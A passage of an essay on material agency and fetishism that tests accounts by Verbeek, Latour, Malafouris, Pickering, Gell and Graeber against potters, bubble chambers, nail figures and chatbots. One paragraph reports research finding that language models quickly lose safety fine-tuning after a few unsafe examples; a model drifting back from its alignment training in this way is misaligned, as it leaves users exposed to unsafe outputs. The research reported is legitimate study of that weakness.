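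In his own chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's collection, Verbeek gives up symmetry and keeps the distinction between people and things. His only objection is to treating them as two separate realms. His central idea is mediation, meaning that a technology in use changes the relation between its user and the world. This can influence what people do. Verbeek (2008), in *Morality in Design*, mentions the coin locks on Dutch supermarket trolleys, which encourage shoppers to put them back. Mediation can also influence what people perceive, a point he takes from Don Ihde. A thermal camera, for instance, shows where a house is losing heat but not the colour of its front door.

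Verbeek concludes that artefacts have a "material" form of intentionality. His reason is that they direct people's actions and experiences, and the Latin word *intendere* means "to direct". He accepts that they are not conscious and cannot do anything deliberately.

He also argues that this directing does not come entirely from designers or users. The first cars went at only 15 kilometres an hour, and people used them for sport and to treat lung disease, because they believed that driving at that speed created thin air that was good for them. Cars changed how people divide their lives between work and leisure only later. Mobile phones seem to have led young people to make fewer appointments, although the designers had not intended this and young people were using them as expected.

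Verbeek's main example is obstetric ultrasound, which is also the subject of his article *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality* (2008). The scan shows the foetus apart from the body of the woman carrying it, which allows decisions about the foetus to be separated from decisions about her. It also provides measurements, such as the thickness of a fold at the back of the neck, which indicates the risk of Down's syndrome. The foetus then becomes a possible patient and, where abortion is available, the parents may come to see the condition as something they could have prevented.

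Expectant parents now have a decision to make, and even refusing the scan is a choice, because they could have had it. Verbeek thinks ultrasound can push parents in different directions. The measurements may lead some to choose an abortion, while the picture may make others feel attached to the child. Writing about his own family, he says that ultrasound "reorganized the relations between our unborn child and ourselves", in a passage quoted in a Public Discourse review.

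According to Verbeek, nobody explicitly wanted parents to be in this position, and the inventors of ultrasound did not even develop it specifically for medical diagnosis. That may be true of the inventors, but it is less true of the people who came after them. Clinicians measure the neck fold to learn about the risk of Down's syndrome, knowing that the parents may act on the result.

Some legislators have gone further by requiring women to have a scan and see the images before an abortion. *Seeing, Feeling, Doing* discusses these laws, which rest on the presumption that seeing the foetus changes how a woman might act towards it. The purpose of the scan here is to influence her decision. This influence is therefore sometimes intended, but it depends on much more than the designers' intentions, since the same machine can be used for screening in a clinic or to comply with such a law.

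It is less clear what the word "intentionality" adds. A coin lock directs shoppers, but it isn't about them in the way a thought can be. Later in the same discussion, Verbeek himself says that, strictly speaking, there is no technological intentionality, only a "hybrid" kind that arises when people and things come together.

### Is influence enough for agency?

Martin Peterson and Andreas Spahn think that Verbeek has mistaken influence for agency. In *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?* (2010), they set out his position as an argument with three premises: technologies actively shape how people live and what they perceive, people and technologies no longer exist separately, and technologies have intentionality. The conclusion is that moral agency is spread over both people and technologies. Peterson and Spahn reject all three premises.

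They accept that technologies affect people, often in ways that are hard to foresee, but deny that this makes technologies active. In their view, the active party is the designer or inventor who decides to produce or sell the technology. They also see no reason to think that people and technologies no longer exist separately. A solar-powered satellite could outlast the human race by decades. Ultrasound may change what people believe about a foetus, but the Pope also changes people's beliefs without ceasing to exist separately from them. Nor does guiding people and encouraging a certain use show that a technology has intentions, since a man-made path through an Alpine valley does both and nobody thinks it has intentions.

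Verbeek replies in his chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's collection that critics have misunderstood him. He says he has probably been asked at least once a month whether we should blame cars for traffic accidents. He claims that neither people nor things, such as cars and scanners, are moral agents by themselves, because moral agency arises from the relations between them. Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers object that courts do not send a murderer's pistol to prison with the murderer. Verbeek answers that we can recognise the pistol's part in the decision to kill without blaming it.

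This reply answers the charge of animism but not the problem of the Alpine path. If directing people is enough to have a share of hybrid agency, the path has a share too. Verbeek would have to say what else is needed, or accept that he is talking about influence. In *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, Klenk (2020) describes influence without calling it agency. Like Tollon, he appeals to affordances, which the path and the scanner both have.

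Peterson and Spahn are too quick to attribute all the activity to designers. The decisions of the first ultrasound engineers explain only a little of why parents now have to choose whether to have a scan. Peterson and Spahn accept that things can change how we judge an action without being agents. *An absurdist ethics of AI* (2025), which draws on Verbeek, gives an example. Someone who knocks a person over through inattention may get nearly all the blame. A driver who hits a person running across a motorway may get much less, partly because the car's speed and restricted view made the person hard to see, although we don't blame the car itself.

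Verbeek also gives an example that is harder for his critics to answer. A Dutch medical journal reported on a patient with Parkinson's disease whose doctors had implanted an electrode in his brain. His symptoms improved markedly, but he began having affairs and spending too much money, and he wasn't really aware that he had changed until his doctors switched the device off. Without it he was bedridden. While it was off, he chose to enter a psychiatric hospital, where he could have it on and the staff could protect him from the consequences of his behaviour. Verbeek says the man's intentions were the product of a hybrid, half human and half technology.

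The electrode did more than transmit anyone's intentions, since neither the surgeons nor the patient had wanted the affairs when they agreed to the operation. Yet the desires it caused were the patient's own, much as a drunk person's desires are their own even though whisky caused them. The patient was also the one who compared the two ways of living and chose between them.

### Which kinds of independence this establishes

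Latour and Verbeek make a good case that technologies have effects their designers did not intend, such as the door closer that kept out the grandmother. The early motorists who drove for the sake of their lungs are evidence of unintended uses. A moderate defender of the carrier view can accept both points, since they already allow for side-effects and for users with purposes of their own. But a device can also change its user's purposes, which is harder for that defender to accept. We cannot then explain everything people do with the device by what they wanted beforehand.

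The examples offer much less support for the other two kinds of independence. The door closer and the scanner work as their engineers expected, and the surprises come from the people around them. None of the devices has goals of its own either. Whenever a new goal appears, it belongs to a person, either the gunman or the patient.

This is a serious limitation when the view is applied to learned systems. Latour's vocabulary classes a gun, a guide dog and a chatbot together as actants, even though the dog, unlike the gun, can want something, such as the sandwich. He could say that the person who turned down the job in another city had formed a new actor with the chatbot, and that this actor reached a decision the person might not have reached alone. That may well be right, but the same description would apply equally well if the person had tossed a coin, so it doesn't distinguish the chatbot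 from the coin.

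## The agency of materials in making

Latour's gun and speed bump are finished artefacts. Some archaeologists and sociologists look at an earlier stage, when the maker is still working and the thing could turn out in many ways. They defend material agency, the thesis that materials and artefacts contribute to action rather than merely receive it. If they are right, the carrier view has a new problem, because an artefact can't simply carry its maker's intentions if the material helped to form them.

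### The potter's wheel

In *At the Potter's Wheel* (2008), the archaeologist Lambros Malafouris bases his case for material agency on a potter centring a lump of clay. In his account, the potter's fingers bend to follow the surface, and what they feel guides the next few seconds of work. An off-centre lump knocks against the hand at every turn of the wheel, so the potter leans in until the knocking stops. The spin throws the clay outwards, and the fingers raise it or press it down. Potters can't plan these pressures in advance or report them afterwards. When asked how hard they gripped or how they knew when to add water, they usually have little to say and would rather demonstrate.

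Malafouris uses an example from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, in which a man fells a tree with an axe. Each stroke depends on the shape that the last one left in the trunk, so the process of correction runs through the tree and the axe as well as the man's eyes, brain and muscles. The man nevertheless says that he cut down the tree. Malafouris prefers this example to the explanation that the brain gives orders and the fingers carry them out.

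Malafouris thinks that people who say this confuse agency with the feeling of being the author of an act. A potter normally has a sense of ownership (these are my hands moving) and a sense of agency (I am the one moving them). He says that experienced potters absorbed in their work still feel that the hands are theirs, but often stop feeling that they are moving them. People can also feel that they are causing something when they aren't, so a potter's feeling of having caused an act doesn't establish what caused it. The psychologist Daniel Wegner imagined someone who always knew, by magic, how a distant branch was about to move in the wind, and who would eventually come to feel that they were moving it.

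Malafouris also cites the physiologist Benjamin Libet, who found that electrical activity in the brain began about 550 milliseconds before a voluntary movement, while people became aware of intending to move only about 200 milliseconds before it. Malafouris infers that conscious will is not the true agent. Even if he is right, the experiments trace the movement only to the brain, so he needs another argument to extend agency to the clay.

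Malafouris draws on the philosopher John Searle, who distinguishes a prior intention, formed before acting, from an intention in action, which exists only in the doing. A potter may decide in advance to make a jug without planning each movement of the thumb. Malafouris connects agency only with intention in action, because a plan has no effect on the world until someone acts. Searle adds that forming any intention requires a "Background" of skills and habits, which he locates in human brains and bodies. Malafouris extends the Background to the clay and the wheel. If they are part of the intention, he argues, then intention is no reason to attribute all the agency to the potter.

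He concludes that agency emerges from the whole activity rather than belonging to the potter or the clay. Sometimes the potter directs the clay, and sometimes the throwing seems to happen to the potter. He calls the two "equal partners", though he accepts that they differ and that one may lead.

Extending the Background is the weakest step in the argument. As with Latour's gunner, a person may need a thing to form an intention without the intention belonging partly to the thing.

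Malafouris is more convincing about time. He says we should decide how long a stretch of activity we are asking about before we ask what caused an act. Over half a second, the wobble of the clay explains the pressure of the thumb better than any plan does, but a customer's order for twelve jugs explains much more over an afternoon. Malafouris plays down such plans because people often depart from them or fail to carry them out. That is true, but the order still explains why the potter made jugs rather than plates.

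### Glaser's bubble chamber

Andrew Pickering, a sociologist of science, describes a similar back-and-forth in the laboratory. *The Mangle of Practice* (Pickering, 1993) defines a resistance as a block on the path to some goal, and an accommodation as whatever the scientist does to get round it, such as changing the apparatus, the theory or the goal. Pickering calls this process the mangle, after the old machine for squeezing water out of washing, because it transforms whatever goes into it in unpredictable ways.

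His main case is Donald Glaser, who was starting his career at the University of Michigan in the early 1950s. Physicists wanted to study the so-called strange particles, which very rarely appeared in their detectors. The usual detector was the cloud chamber, a tank of vapour under pressure. When the physicist released the pressure, droplets formed tracks along the paths of charged particles, and a camera recorded them. Glaser reasoned that a denser filling would give the particles more to hit. He tried a series of liquids and solids, but none produced anything like a track until 1952, when he used a superheated liquid in which bubbles formed along the particles' paths.

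Glaser wanted to use this bubble chamber on cosmic rays, which arrive unpredictably. Physicists with cloud chambers used a small electronic detector to set off the chamber whenever a ray passed. Glaser wired up his chamber the same way and got no tracks. He tried one trigger after another, including the faint "plink" of the liquid as it began to boil, and added carbon dioxide to slow the bubbles down, but nothing worked. He realized that the chamber took longer to expand than the tracks lasted, so he gave up on cosmic rays and turned to particle accelerators, where the particles arrive on schedule.

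This was a change of goal. Glaser had hoped to save cosmic-ray physics, partly because he disliked the "factory environment" around the big accelerators. He still tried to keep his work small by filling a chamber with xenon, which is far denser than the liquid hydrogen that Luis Alvarez's large group was using at Berkeley. The xenon chamber showed no tracks either at first. Adding ethylene, as colleagues at Los Alamos suggested, produced tracks and led physicists to replace the theory of bubble formation that Glaser had relied on all along. Glaser had invented the bubble chamber with one graduate student and $2,000 from his university, but the xenon project had nine people on its payroll, and their salaries alone came to about $25,000.

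Pickering (2012), in *The Robustness of Science and the Dance of Agency*, describes such work as alternating between active and passive phases. Glaser set up his apparatus, stood back and filmed what it did, then rebuilt it, eventually ending up with a machine that worked without him.

Pickering holds that nothing present at the start determined which arrangements would fail. He may overstate this. In his Nobel lecture, Glaser (1960) explained that he had rejected chemical and solid systems because they would probably be too hard to reset within a few seconds. He had therefore ruled out some options by reasoning, though he could not have reasoned his way to the ethylene.

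Pickering also uses this account to answer Collins and Yearley, who had argued that only scientists have the expertise to say what things do. He says that scientists don't know either before the experiment, so a sociologist can follow them as they find out.

Pickering rejects Latour's symmetry between people and things on one point. People imagine a future state of affairs and try to bring it about, and he sees no reason to think that televisions or DNA molecules do. When Glaser's chamber showed no tracks, this counted as a resistance only because he was looking for them.

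### The strong thesis and the weak thesis

Malafouris and Pickering agree that materials help shape what people do, but disagree about how alike people and materials are. Kirchhoff's 2009 paper *Material Agency* divides the whole field by this disagreement.

Kirchhoff gives the example of a drive from Copenhagen to Berlin. The driver could rely on a memorised route, but is more likely to use a road map and then follow the signs. According to the strong thesis, which Kirchhoff finds in Latour and the archaeologist Bjørnar Olsen, there is no principled difference between what the signs and the driver contribute to finding the way. Kirchhoff defends the weak thesis, which holds that the driver and the signs form a single causal system, and that we misunderstand the journey if we leave out the signs. But it also holds that the human body makes a contribution that nothing else can replace.

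Kirchhoff sets two conditions for ascribing agency to material culture. The ontological condition is that things exist in the world alongside people, animals and plants, and have agency only through their relations with people. He adds that these relations are asymmetrical, since a thing's agency differs in kind from a person's. For example, only a creature with hands and arms to swing an axe can chop with it. The epistemological condition is that things have real qualities that shape how people perceive and understand the world. A blind man's cane meets this condition by letting him feel the pavement at its tip.

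Kirchhoff regards the conditions as individually necessary and jointly sufficient, but they exclude almost nothing. He says that *all* material entities have qualities that shape human understanding, and his examples include the hole in the ozone layer. If everything has material agency, we learn little from being told that a particular thing has it.

Malafouris is closer to the strong thesis. He compares the potter to the robot "tortoises" that the scientist Grey Walter built around 1950, which could only avoid obstacles and seek light but behaved in surprisingly complex ways. He admits that the comparison leaves out much of what it means to be human, but thinks it leaves out nothing important to being an agent. Pickering is closer to the weak thesis, though he thinks people differ from things in having goals, while Kirchhoff locates the difference in the body.

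### Clay wants nothing

Critics can object that clay resists the potter but wants nothing. If the wall of a jug collapses, only the potter is disappointed.

Wanting something affects what a person contributes to an activity. Disappointment is therefore relevant even if, as defenders of the strong thesis could reply, they are comparing only contributions. After the collapse, the potter starts again with thicker walls. When one trigger failed, Glaser tried another, and when they had all failed, he found a different use for the chamber. The clay and the superheated liquid did nothing comparable. Clay that is kept from sagging doesn't try another way to sag. This is a principled difference in what people and materials contribute, so the strong thesis fails.

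The weak thesis still holds, because it never implied that clay wants anything. Pickering defends a similarly modest use of the word "agency" against colleagues who thought it implied intention. He quotes William Whewell, who wrote in 1841 that various agencies, among them men, horses, wind and steam, could do the same work. This is causal agency, which clay clearly has, as does anything else that has effects, even a pothole.

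But the weak thesis is still a problem for the carrier view. Glaser began with only a rough aim, and his materials' behaviour led him to change the chamber's filling, its purpose and even the size of his team. A defender of the carrier view can fairly reply that Glaser did intend the ethylene by the end, and that the finished chamber carried this later intention. But this means that we can't explain the chamber by what he wanted at the start.

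### A neural network as a material

Some artists and designers now describe AI models as a material too. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (2026) describes artists who treat trained models as having grain and resistances. The most detailed case comes from music. In *Explainable AI through the Lens of Material Agency*, Zheng, Xambó Sedó and Bryan-Kinns (2026) treat neural audio models as a material with tendencies that people learn through practice, rather than as a partner in creating music.

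These models are autoencoders. An encoder compresses a sound into lists of numbers, and a decoder turns the numbers back into sound. Musicians can bypass the encoder and feed numbers into the decoder to produce new sounds. Few of the numbers correspond to anything as familiar as pitch, so musicians have to explore by ear. The team's toolkit, Latent Terrain, lets them do this by moving a stylus across a tablet. In an earlier workshop, Zheng, Xambó Sedó and Bryan-Kinns (2025) asked eighteen musicians to experiment with gestures and write scores, and found that the musicians developed performance techniques.

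Four artists then made works with the toolkit. Jiatong Liu, who built a virtual gallery around the sounds of old Beijing courtyard houses, described learning by trial and error to deal with the model's unpredictability without getting rid of it entirely. Dan Hearn, who made an ambient soundtrack, said the autoencoder gradually found its place in his existing way of working. These accounts are good evidence of how the work felt to the artists. But all four are enthusiasts and co-authors of the team's companion paper, and their accounts can't show whether a model contributes more than any other unfamiliar instrument would.

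That paper, *Latent Terrain* (Zheng, Yoshida and colleagues, 2026), contains a clearer example of resistance. The team trained a small network to convert each point on the tablet into numbers for the decoder. They wanted phrases in which the sound changes quickly, but ordinary networks of this type tend to learn smooth curves, and theirs flattened the changes. They solved this by first converting each point into a set of sine and cosine values. In a test on drum sounds with one of the autoencoders, a standard measure of the gap between generated and original audio fell from about 28 to 2.4, close to the 2.3 scored by the autoencoder alone. The team adds that other designers have made remarkable instruments with smooth networks, so the smoothness was a resistance only for people who wanted something else, as Pickering would expect.

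Training a language model is like throwing a pot in some respects. Engineers can't specify the result in advance, so they choose the examples, start the run, look at what comes out and try again. Researchers have also measured a kind of resistance in models. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, fine-tuned models on up to 10,000 examples of safe answers and then on far fewer unsafe ones. The models that had seen the most safe examples lost their good behaviour fastest, and the decline then slowed as they neared their behaviour before fine-tuning. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports a rapid return to the baseline, however long the original fine-tuning lasted.

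Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the stiffer one stretches less. In their theory, the size of a training dataset corresponds to stiffness. If a model has learned from a thousand times as much pretraining text as fine-tuning text, a small disturbance damages what it learned in fine-tuning roughly a thousand times as much as what it learned in pretraining. They tested only small models, with at most 13 billion parameters. But if the theory is right, it explains the resistance without assuming that the model wants to stay as it was.

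The likeness does not extend to touch. A potter feels the clay move and corrects it at once, while someone training a large model may wait days for test results, which is closer to work in Glaser's laboratory. The musicians hear an immediate response to the stylus, but they are usually playing a trained autoencoder that their gestures do not change, whereas every touch changes the clay.

AI systems also respond differently from craft materials. *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (2026) contrasts the physical resistance of craft materials with AI systems, which return an interpretation of what the designer asked for. Clay may sag as a potter shapes it, but it doesn't interpret instructions, so it can't misread them or suggest making something else.

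Finally, a pot stops changing shape once it is fired, but a trained model goes on producing new outputs. The bubble chamber is a better comparison because it kept producing tracks that no physicist had chosen. But physicists could explain each track by a particle that had passed through the liquid. To explain the chatbot's advice about the job in another city, we would have to look at the question, the instructions its developers had added and how training had changed billions of parameters.

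## The fetish as a made object with power over its makers

Someone who turns down a job on a chatbot's advice is more likely to say that the chatbot thought the job was a bad idea than to explain the advice by billions of parameters. Anthropologists have long studied people who treat objects as agents, and their oldest word for such an object is "fetish". A fetish is a made or chosen thing that people treat as having power over them, even over those who made it. European traders in West Africa first used the word as an insult, for what they took to be a foolish mistake about mere things. Several anthropologists have since argued that the traders were the ones who misunderstood.

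### A traders' word

In *The Problem of the Fetish, II*, William Pietz (1987) traces the word "fetish" back to the Latin adjective *facticius*, from the verb for "to make", which the Roman writer Pliny applied to goods for sale. Ladanum, an aromatic gum, was natural if it dripped from Arabian plants and hardened on the ground, but *facticius* if people in Cyprus had rolled the plants into bundles and sweated the juice out. The word could also mean fake. Pliny warned of salt that sellers had reddened with ochre or ground crockery, and advised buyers to test it with water, which washed off the colour.

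Early Christian writers adopted the word. Tertullian condemned wrestlers for building an artificial body, as if to outdo God's work. By the late Middle Ages, Portuguese had a word derived from it, *feitiço*, for the objects and practices of witchcraft. Portuguese sailors brought the term to West Africa in the fifteenth century, and during the sixteenth it became *fetisso* in the pidgin of the coastal trade.

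Pietz calls *fetisso* a middleman's word. It covered many African objects and customs that had little in common, and Pietz accepts that it misrepresented them. But it let people with no shared religion or law swear oaths to each other and do business more or less peacefully. It also gave Europeans a way to explain why some Africans would not trade on terms Europeans considered rational. Protestant merchants claimed that Africans personified material objects, especially European technology, and so misunderstood cause and effect.

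The best-known version of the charge comes from Willem Bosman, a Dutch merchant whose account of the coast appeared in 1704. His informant at Ouidah told him that anyone starting something important went outside and took the first creature he met as a god, or a stone or piece of wood if he met none. Pietz (1985) recounts in *The Problem of the Fetish, I* that Enlightenment writers built a general theory of primitive religion on such reports, and that Charles de Brosses coined the French word for fetishism in 1757.

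Pietz's main thesis is that the fetish arose from the encounter between several cultures and belonged to no single one. Africans had their own words for these objects, and R. S. Rattray, who studied the Ashanti, wanted to replace "fetish" with the Akan word *suman*. Europeans already had the idea of idolatry, but it did not fit. An idol is an image, and its worshippers look to the god it resembles. The traders described objects that resembled nothing and had power as lumps of matter. Pietz thinks this raised a new question for Europeans about how a material object could have any value beyond its usefulness and its price.

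This is convincing as a history of a European idea, but it leaves a large gap, because Pietz says plainly that he is not concerned with what West Africans themselves thought. Wyatt MacGaffey, an anthropologist of the Kongo people, pointed out that Africans nearly always talked about these objects in terms of invisible spirits and spoken agreements, not as bare matter. If MacGaffey is right, the traders had partly described their own outlook. They had little basis for mocking other people's attachment to trinkets, since most of them had come for gold, and a European who spent a year in one of the coastal forts had about an even chance of dying there.

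### Gell's Toyota and the soldier's mines

In *Art and Agency*, the British anthropologist Alfred Gell (1998) asks how people in any society come to treat a thing as an agent. He bases his answer on a kind of guesswork that logicians call abduction. For example, a fire would produce smoke, so when we see smoke, we infer that there is probably a fire. The reasoning is invalid, because smoke can have other causes, but nobody could get by without it. We infer friendliness from a smile in the same way, and someone who finds a suggestively chipped stone on a beach may infer that a prehistoric person made it to cut with.

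Gell calls anything we reason from an "index", and he is interested in indexes from which people infer that somebody acted. He points out that we cannot observe intentions directly, even another person's. We recognise an agent only after something has happened nearby that seems to require one. People can therefore make the same inference about a doll or a statue. Gell defines an agent as any person or thing that people *believe* has set events in motion through will or intention. He acknowledges that many such beliefs would not survive a philosopher's scrutiny, but says that an anthropologist's job is to describe them anyway.

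The best example is Gell's own car, a Toyota his family called Olly. He thought of it as considerate because it broke down only when this caused no great inconvenience. If it ever failed in the middle of the night, far from home, he would regard this as "an act of gross treachery" and blame the car, not himself or his mechanics. He knew that this was bizarre and guessed that 99 per cent of car owners feel much the same. But he did not think the car had goals of its own, apart from what his family used it for. It was an agent only in relation to him, when it left him stranded at the roadside. When he kicked it, he was the agent and the car was the "patient", his term for the one acted upon.

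This leads Gell to distinguish primary agents, which have intentions, from secondary agents, which are the artefacts through which primary agents have their effects. He insists that secondary agents are not agents only figuratively, and uses the landmines that Pol Pot's soldiers laid in Cambodia to argue for this. Johnson also used a landmine as an example, but to show that people's intentions lie behind what artefacts do. Gell agrees that the soldiers were to blame, since they, unlike the mines, could have acted differently. But he says that without mines they would have been mere men, whereas with a box of them each soldier could kill in dozens of places at once, long after he had gone. Gell concludes that the mines were as much parts of the soldier as his fingerprints were.

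Calling both the car and the mine secondary agents obscures how different they are. Olly's treachery exists only in Gell's reaction to it; a driver who felt nothing would just have a faulty engine. A mine kills a child who has no idea it is there, so it has causal agency whatever anyone believes, though the hostility behind it is the soldier's. Defenders of the carrier view could accept nearly everything Gell says about the mine, since it carries the soldier's intention to places and times he cannot reach himself. They might only object to counting it as part of him.

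### The nail figure

Gell's richest example is the *nkisi* (plural *minkisi*), a carved figure from the Kongo region of central Africa, often in human form and studded with nails. Gell thinks museum visitors, who tend to see the figure as a victim like a pierced saint, are quite wrong. He explains how people made and used one, relying on a description R. Dennett (not the philosopher) published in 1906.

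People first held a meeting to decide whose soul should enter the figure. They chose a boy of great spirit or, preferably, a daring hunter. Then they went into the bush and called his name while a priest cut down a tree, which was said to gush blood. The priest killed a fowl and mixed its blood with the tree's. The person they had named was supposed to die within ten days. Once the figure was made, people came before it to swear to keep a promise, or to ask it to kill someone who had injured them, and drove a nail into it as they spoke. The dead person's soul was believed to enforce the promise or carry out the killing.

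Gell describes the object as alternating between patient and agent through these steps. The tree is a patient when the priest fells it and an agent when it brings about the hunter's death. The figure is a patient again as each nail goes in, and an agent when it punishes. It can act because of what people have done to it. Gell traces the whole sequence back to two people, the priest who made the figure and the hunter whose skill in killing now belongs to it. To anyone who knew all this, the figure was "the visible knot which ties together an invisible skein of relations".

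In *Authorless Authority* (2016), the anthropologist Carlo Severi returned to these figures and questioned whether a ritual object's power can be traced so neatly to persons. He thinks the authority of a nail figure has no single author. The figure combines the identities of several beings, but only within the ritual.

Severi's account better explains how the figure can be used to judge disputes. If it only conveyed the priest's decisions, a man in dispute with the priest's brother would be foolish to swear on it. Both sides can submit to it because it belongs to neither. A court has authority over litigants for a similar reason, even though everyone knows that people built the courthouse and wrote the laws. But Severi, like Gell, describes what the figure is to the people who take part, and neither gives us a reason to think that the wood intends anything.

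### Making a power that can punish you

Graeber (2005) argues in *Fetishism as social creativity* that the original African fetishes fit the usual account of fetishism badly, because their makers had not forgotten making them. In that account, people make something, forget that they made it and then bow down to it. Marx had this pattern in mind when he applied the word to commodities.

David Graeber, an American anthropologist, noticed how often old sources use the phrase "*making* fetish". Bosman reported that when people on the coast wanted to confirm an obligation, they proposed to make fetish on it. They drank an oath-draught and called on the fetish to kill them if they broke their word. Europeans joined in, sometimes with new rituals that combined Bibles, beads and bits of wood, because otherwise nobody would have trusted them enough to trade. Graeber complains that Pietz, despite his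 interest in the word, overlooks this use of it.

One of Graeber's two main cases comes from the Tiv of central Nigeria in the early twentieth century. Tiv owed duties to their kin, but at markets they met people they could not trace a close relationship to. Each important market therefore had an *akombo*, an object that embodied a peace agreement among the lineages who traded there. The lineages promised to deal fairly and not to steal or brawl, and sealed the promise by pouring the blood of a sacrifice over the object. The object would then strike down anyone who broke the promise. Tiv often compared these objects to the certificates the colonial government issued to authorise markets, which suggests that they understood what the objects were for.

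His other case is the Kongo nail figure, whose commercial role he emphasizes more than Gell does. A text by Kongo Christians describes a figure named Lunkanka, so fierce that it destroyed whole villages, crushing chests and knotting intestines. If a man agreed to become another's client, which bound him to the other man's village, both might drive nails into Lunkanka to seal the agreement. The nails were meant to anger it. According to MacGaffey, *minkisi* policed markets, protected property and enforced contracts throughout the nineteenth-century Kongo economy.

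Graeber compares this to the political theory of Thomas Hobbes, who argued in 1651 that people escape a war of all against all by setting up a power strong enough to hold them to their agreements. MacGaffey found Kongo texts that praise *minkisi* for preventing such a war. Suppose two traders could each gain by cheating the other once. If both swear on Lunkanka, and each expects the other to fear it, they can risk giving credit. Their trade then depends on a power that had no hold over them before they swore. Graeber stresses that such arrangements came into existence only because everyone acted as if the object could punish them, and he concludes that a fetish is "a god under process of construction".

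In Madagascar, where Graeber did his fieldwork, people never quite finished constructing their charms. Some charms began as private medicine and became guardians of the kingdom, with names, keepers and festivals. Others faded away, or people exposed them as frauds and threw them out.

There is strong evidence that people knew they were making something, but weaker evidence that they knew they were making its power. Someone who makes a lightning rod doesn't think they made the lightning. Similarly, Kongo people, who filled their figures with medicines and earth from graves to connect them with the dead, may have believed they were capturing a power that already existed. Graeber says only that those involved were "not entirely unaware" of what they were doing.

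### Can the charm stop hail?

Graeber writes, however, that Lunkanka cannot really tie anyone's intestines in knots, and that Ravololona, a royal charm of Madagascar, cannot really keep hail off the crops. He thinks their power, like political power in general, exists only if other people think it does.

The Brazilian anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro objected to this in *Who Is Afraid of the Ontological Wolf?* (2015). He argued that Graeber decides in advance that no charm can stop hail, so he has to explain the charm's power through a theory of society that he brought with him. This makes the people who use the charm wrong about their own world and the visiting anthropologist right about it. Viveiros de Castro wants anthropologists to let other people's ideas disturb their assumptions about what exists, rather than judge the ideas by those assumptions.

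In *Radical alterity is just another way of saying “reality”* (2015), Graeber replies that the Malagasy people he knew reflected a good deal on what anyone could know about medicine and charms, and that his own doubts came partly from theirs. He accuses anthropologists of typically ignoring this sort of reflection. He also borrows the philosopher Roy Bhaskar's "epistemic fallacy", the mistake of treating questions about what exists as questions about what we can know. He prefers to combine realism about the world with tolerance for many theories of it.

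Graeber has the stronger argument, at least about hail charms. People who throw out a fraudulent charm already distinguish charms that work from charms that don't, so an anthropologist who asks whether a charm works is asking a question they already ask. Taking people seriously must include taking their doubts seriously. But Viveiros de Castro is right that Graeber's position still differs from theirs, because a farmer can suspect one charm or charm-seller and trust the rest, while Graeber rules out all of them.

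If we accept Graeber's account, the object has no agency of its own, but its power over people is real. A man who breaks his oath may find that nobody will trade with him, and he cannot prevent this by ceasing to believe in Lunkanka. The power comes from everyone who swore or watched. It can work against what a person wants today because he and others wanted something else last year. This is consistent with the carrier view, since every intention involved is still a human one. But that view tends to leave out the fact that the group could not have bound itself so effectively without an object to drive nails into.

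### Latour's factish

Latour drew a bolder conclusion from the same encounter on the coast. In *On the Modern Cult of the Factish Gods*, he imagines the Portuguese, who are themselves wearing amulets of the Virgin and the saints, asking some Africans whether they made their idols with their own hands and whether the idols are true gods. The Africans answer yes to both. This scandalises the Portuguese, who assume that an idol cannot be both handmade and a true god. Latour thinks the Africans are right, and that the question is a bad one because it rests on this assumption.

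Latour joins the words "fact" and "fetish", both of which go back to the Latin for "made", into "factish", his word for something that is autonomous because its makers made it well. His model is the laboratory. To study the ferment that turns sugar into lactic acid, Louis Pasteur had to extract it, feed it and grow it under conditions that he arranged with great care. Latour argues that this work made the ferment more independent of Pasteur, because it let everyone see what the ferment did by itself, without confusing its effects with those of an impurity. Latour adds that makers are always a little surprised by what they have made.

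The effort people put into making a thing does not always subtract from what the thing itself does. Donald Glaser's bubble chamber, for example, took months of adjustment before it would record particles without his constant attention. But autonomy in this sense only means that a thing keeps working without its maker's help and regardless of what its maker wants. Pasteur's ferment and a well-built speed bump both have this autonomy, but that doesn't show whether either has aims.

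Latour's word also covers up the difference between things that act whether or not anyone knows about them and things whose power depends on people knowing about them. Milk goes sour in villages where nobody has heard of Pasteur, but on Graeber's account, Lunkanka has no hold over a stranger who has never heard of it and whose partners haven't either. Latour would complain that this distinction brings back the division between facts and beliefs that he wanted to get rid of. But a doctor whose patient has fallen ill after a quarrel needs the distinction, because an antidote will help if the cause was a poison but not if it was a curse.

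### Chatbots as a test for Gell

A chatbot is like the ferment in that it works regardless of what its user believes about it. Someone who takes it for a kind of search engine will still get four paragraphs about the job in another city. But the personality that many users sense behind the answer may be more like Olly's treachery.

Gell died before any of this, but his theory predicts that people will treat a thing as an agent in particular situations, when they see in it what they would normally explain by a mind. They will do so without supposing that the thing has a life apart from them. If they know that it is an artefact, they will usually think of whoever made it. Gell says that we imagine how a painting came about from the painter's standpoint, never from the canvas's. Looking at Vermeer's *Lacemaker*, he could follow the artist's procedure up to a point, but then he was lost, and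 the picture seemed to belong to another world. He called this being captivated, and he had earlier described art as a "technology of enchantment".

In *The Magical Power of Words in Large Language Models*, Malefyt and Artz (2026) argue that writing a good chatbot prompt is a form of ritual magic. They say a prompt, like a spell, needs precise words, a proper setting and the right sequence. They also draw on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that some utterances do things, as when an official changes a couple's status by pronouncing them married. Malefyt and Artz think that a prompt beginning "You are an expert qualitative researcher" likewise transforms the model into the persona it names.

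The essay's evidence consists mainly of prompts from research tools that Artz built. One is for drawing up a codebook, the list of labels that researchers use to sort interview material, and another is for applying every relevant code to a passage. These are sensible instructions, but the essay doesn't test whether their ritual character affects the results. "Tell me about marketing" gets a worse result than a request for three digital strategies for a small business in 200 words, and the obvious explanation is that the second request contains more information. The essay also cites a field experiment in which individuals using AI matched the quality of two-person teams, but this is evidence that AI is useful, not that the ritual character of prompts matters.

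The comparison with weddings is flawed because a prompt does not depend on recognition. An official's words marry people because the community recognises the official's authority, just as Lunkanka's nails bound people who recognised Lunkanka. A prompt changes which words the model is likely to produce next, and would do so even if nobody had ever heard of ritual. Malefyt and Artz partly accept this, since they attribute the magic to skill rather than belief, but they also write that the model "comes alive" for an expert user. Their essay modestly supports Gell, because when they cannot retrace how a result was made, they look for a person behind it. However, they settle on the writer of the prompt, whereas Gell would have expected us to think of the engineers.

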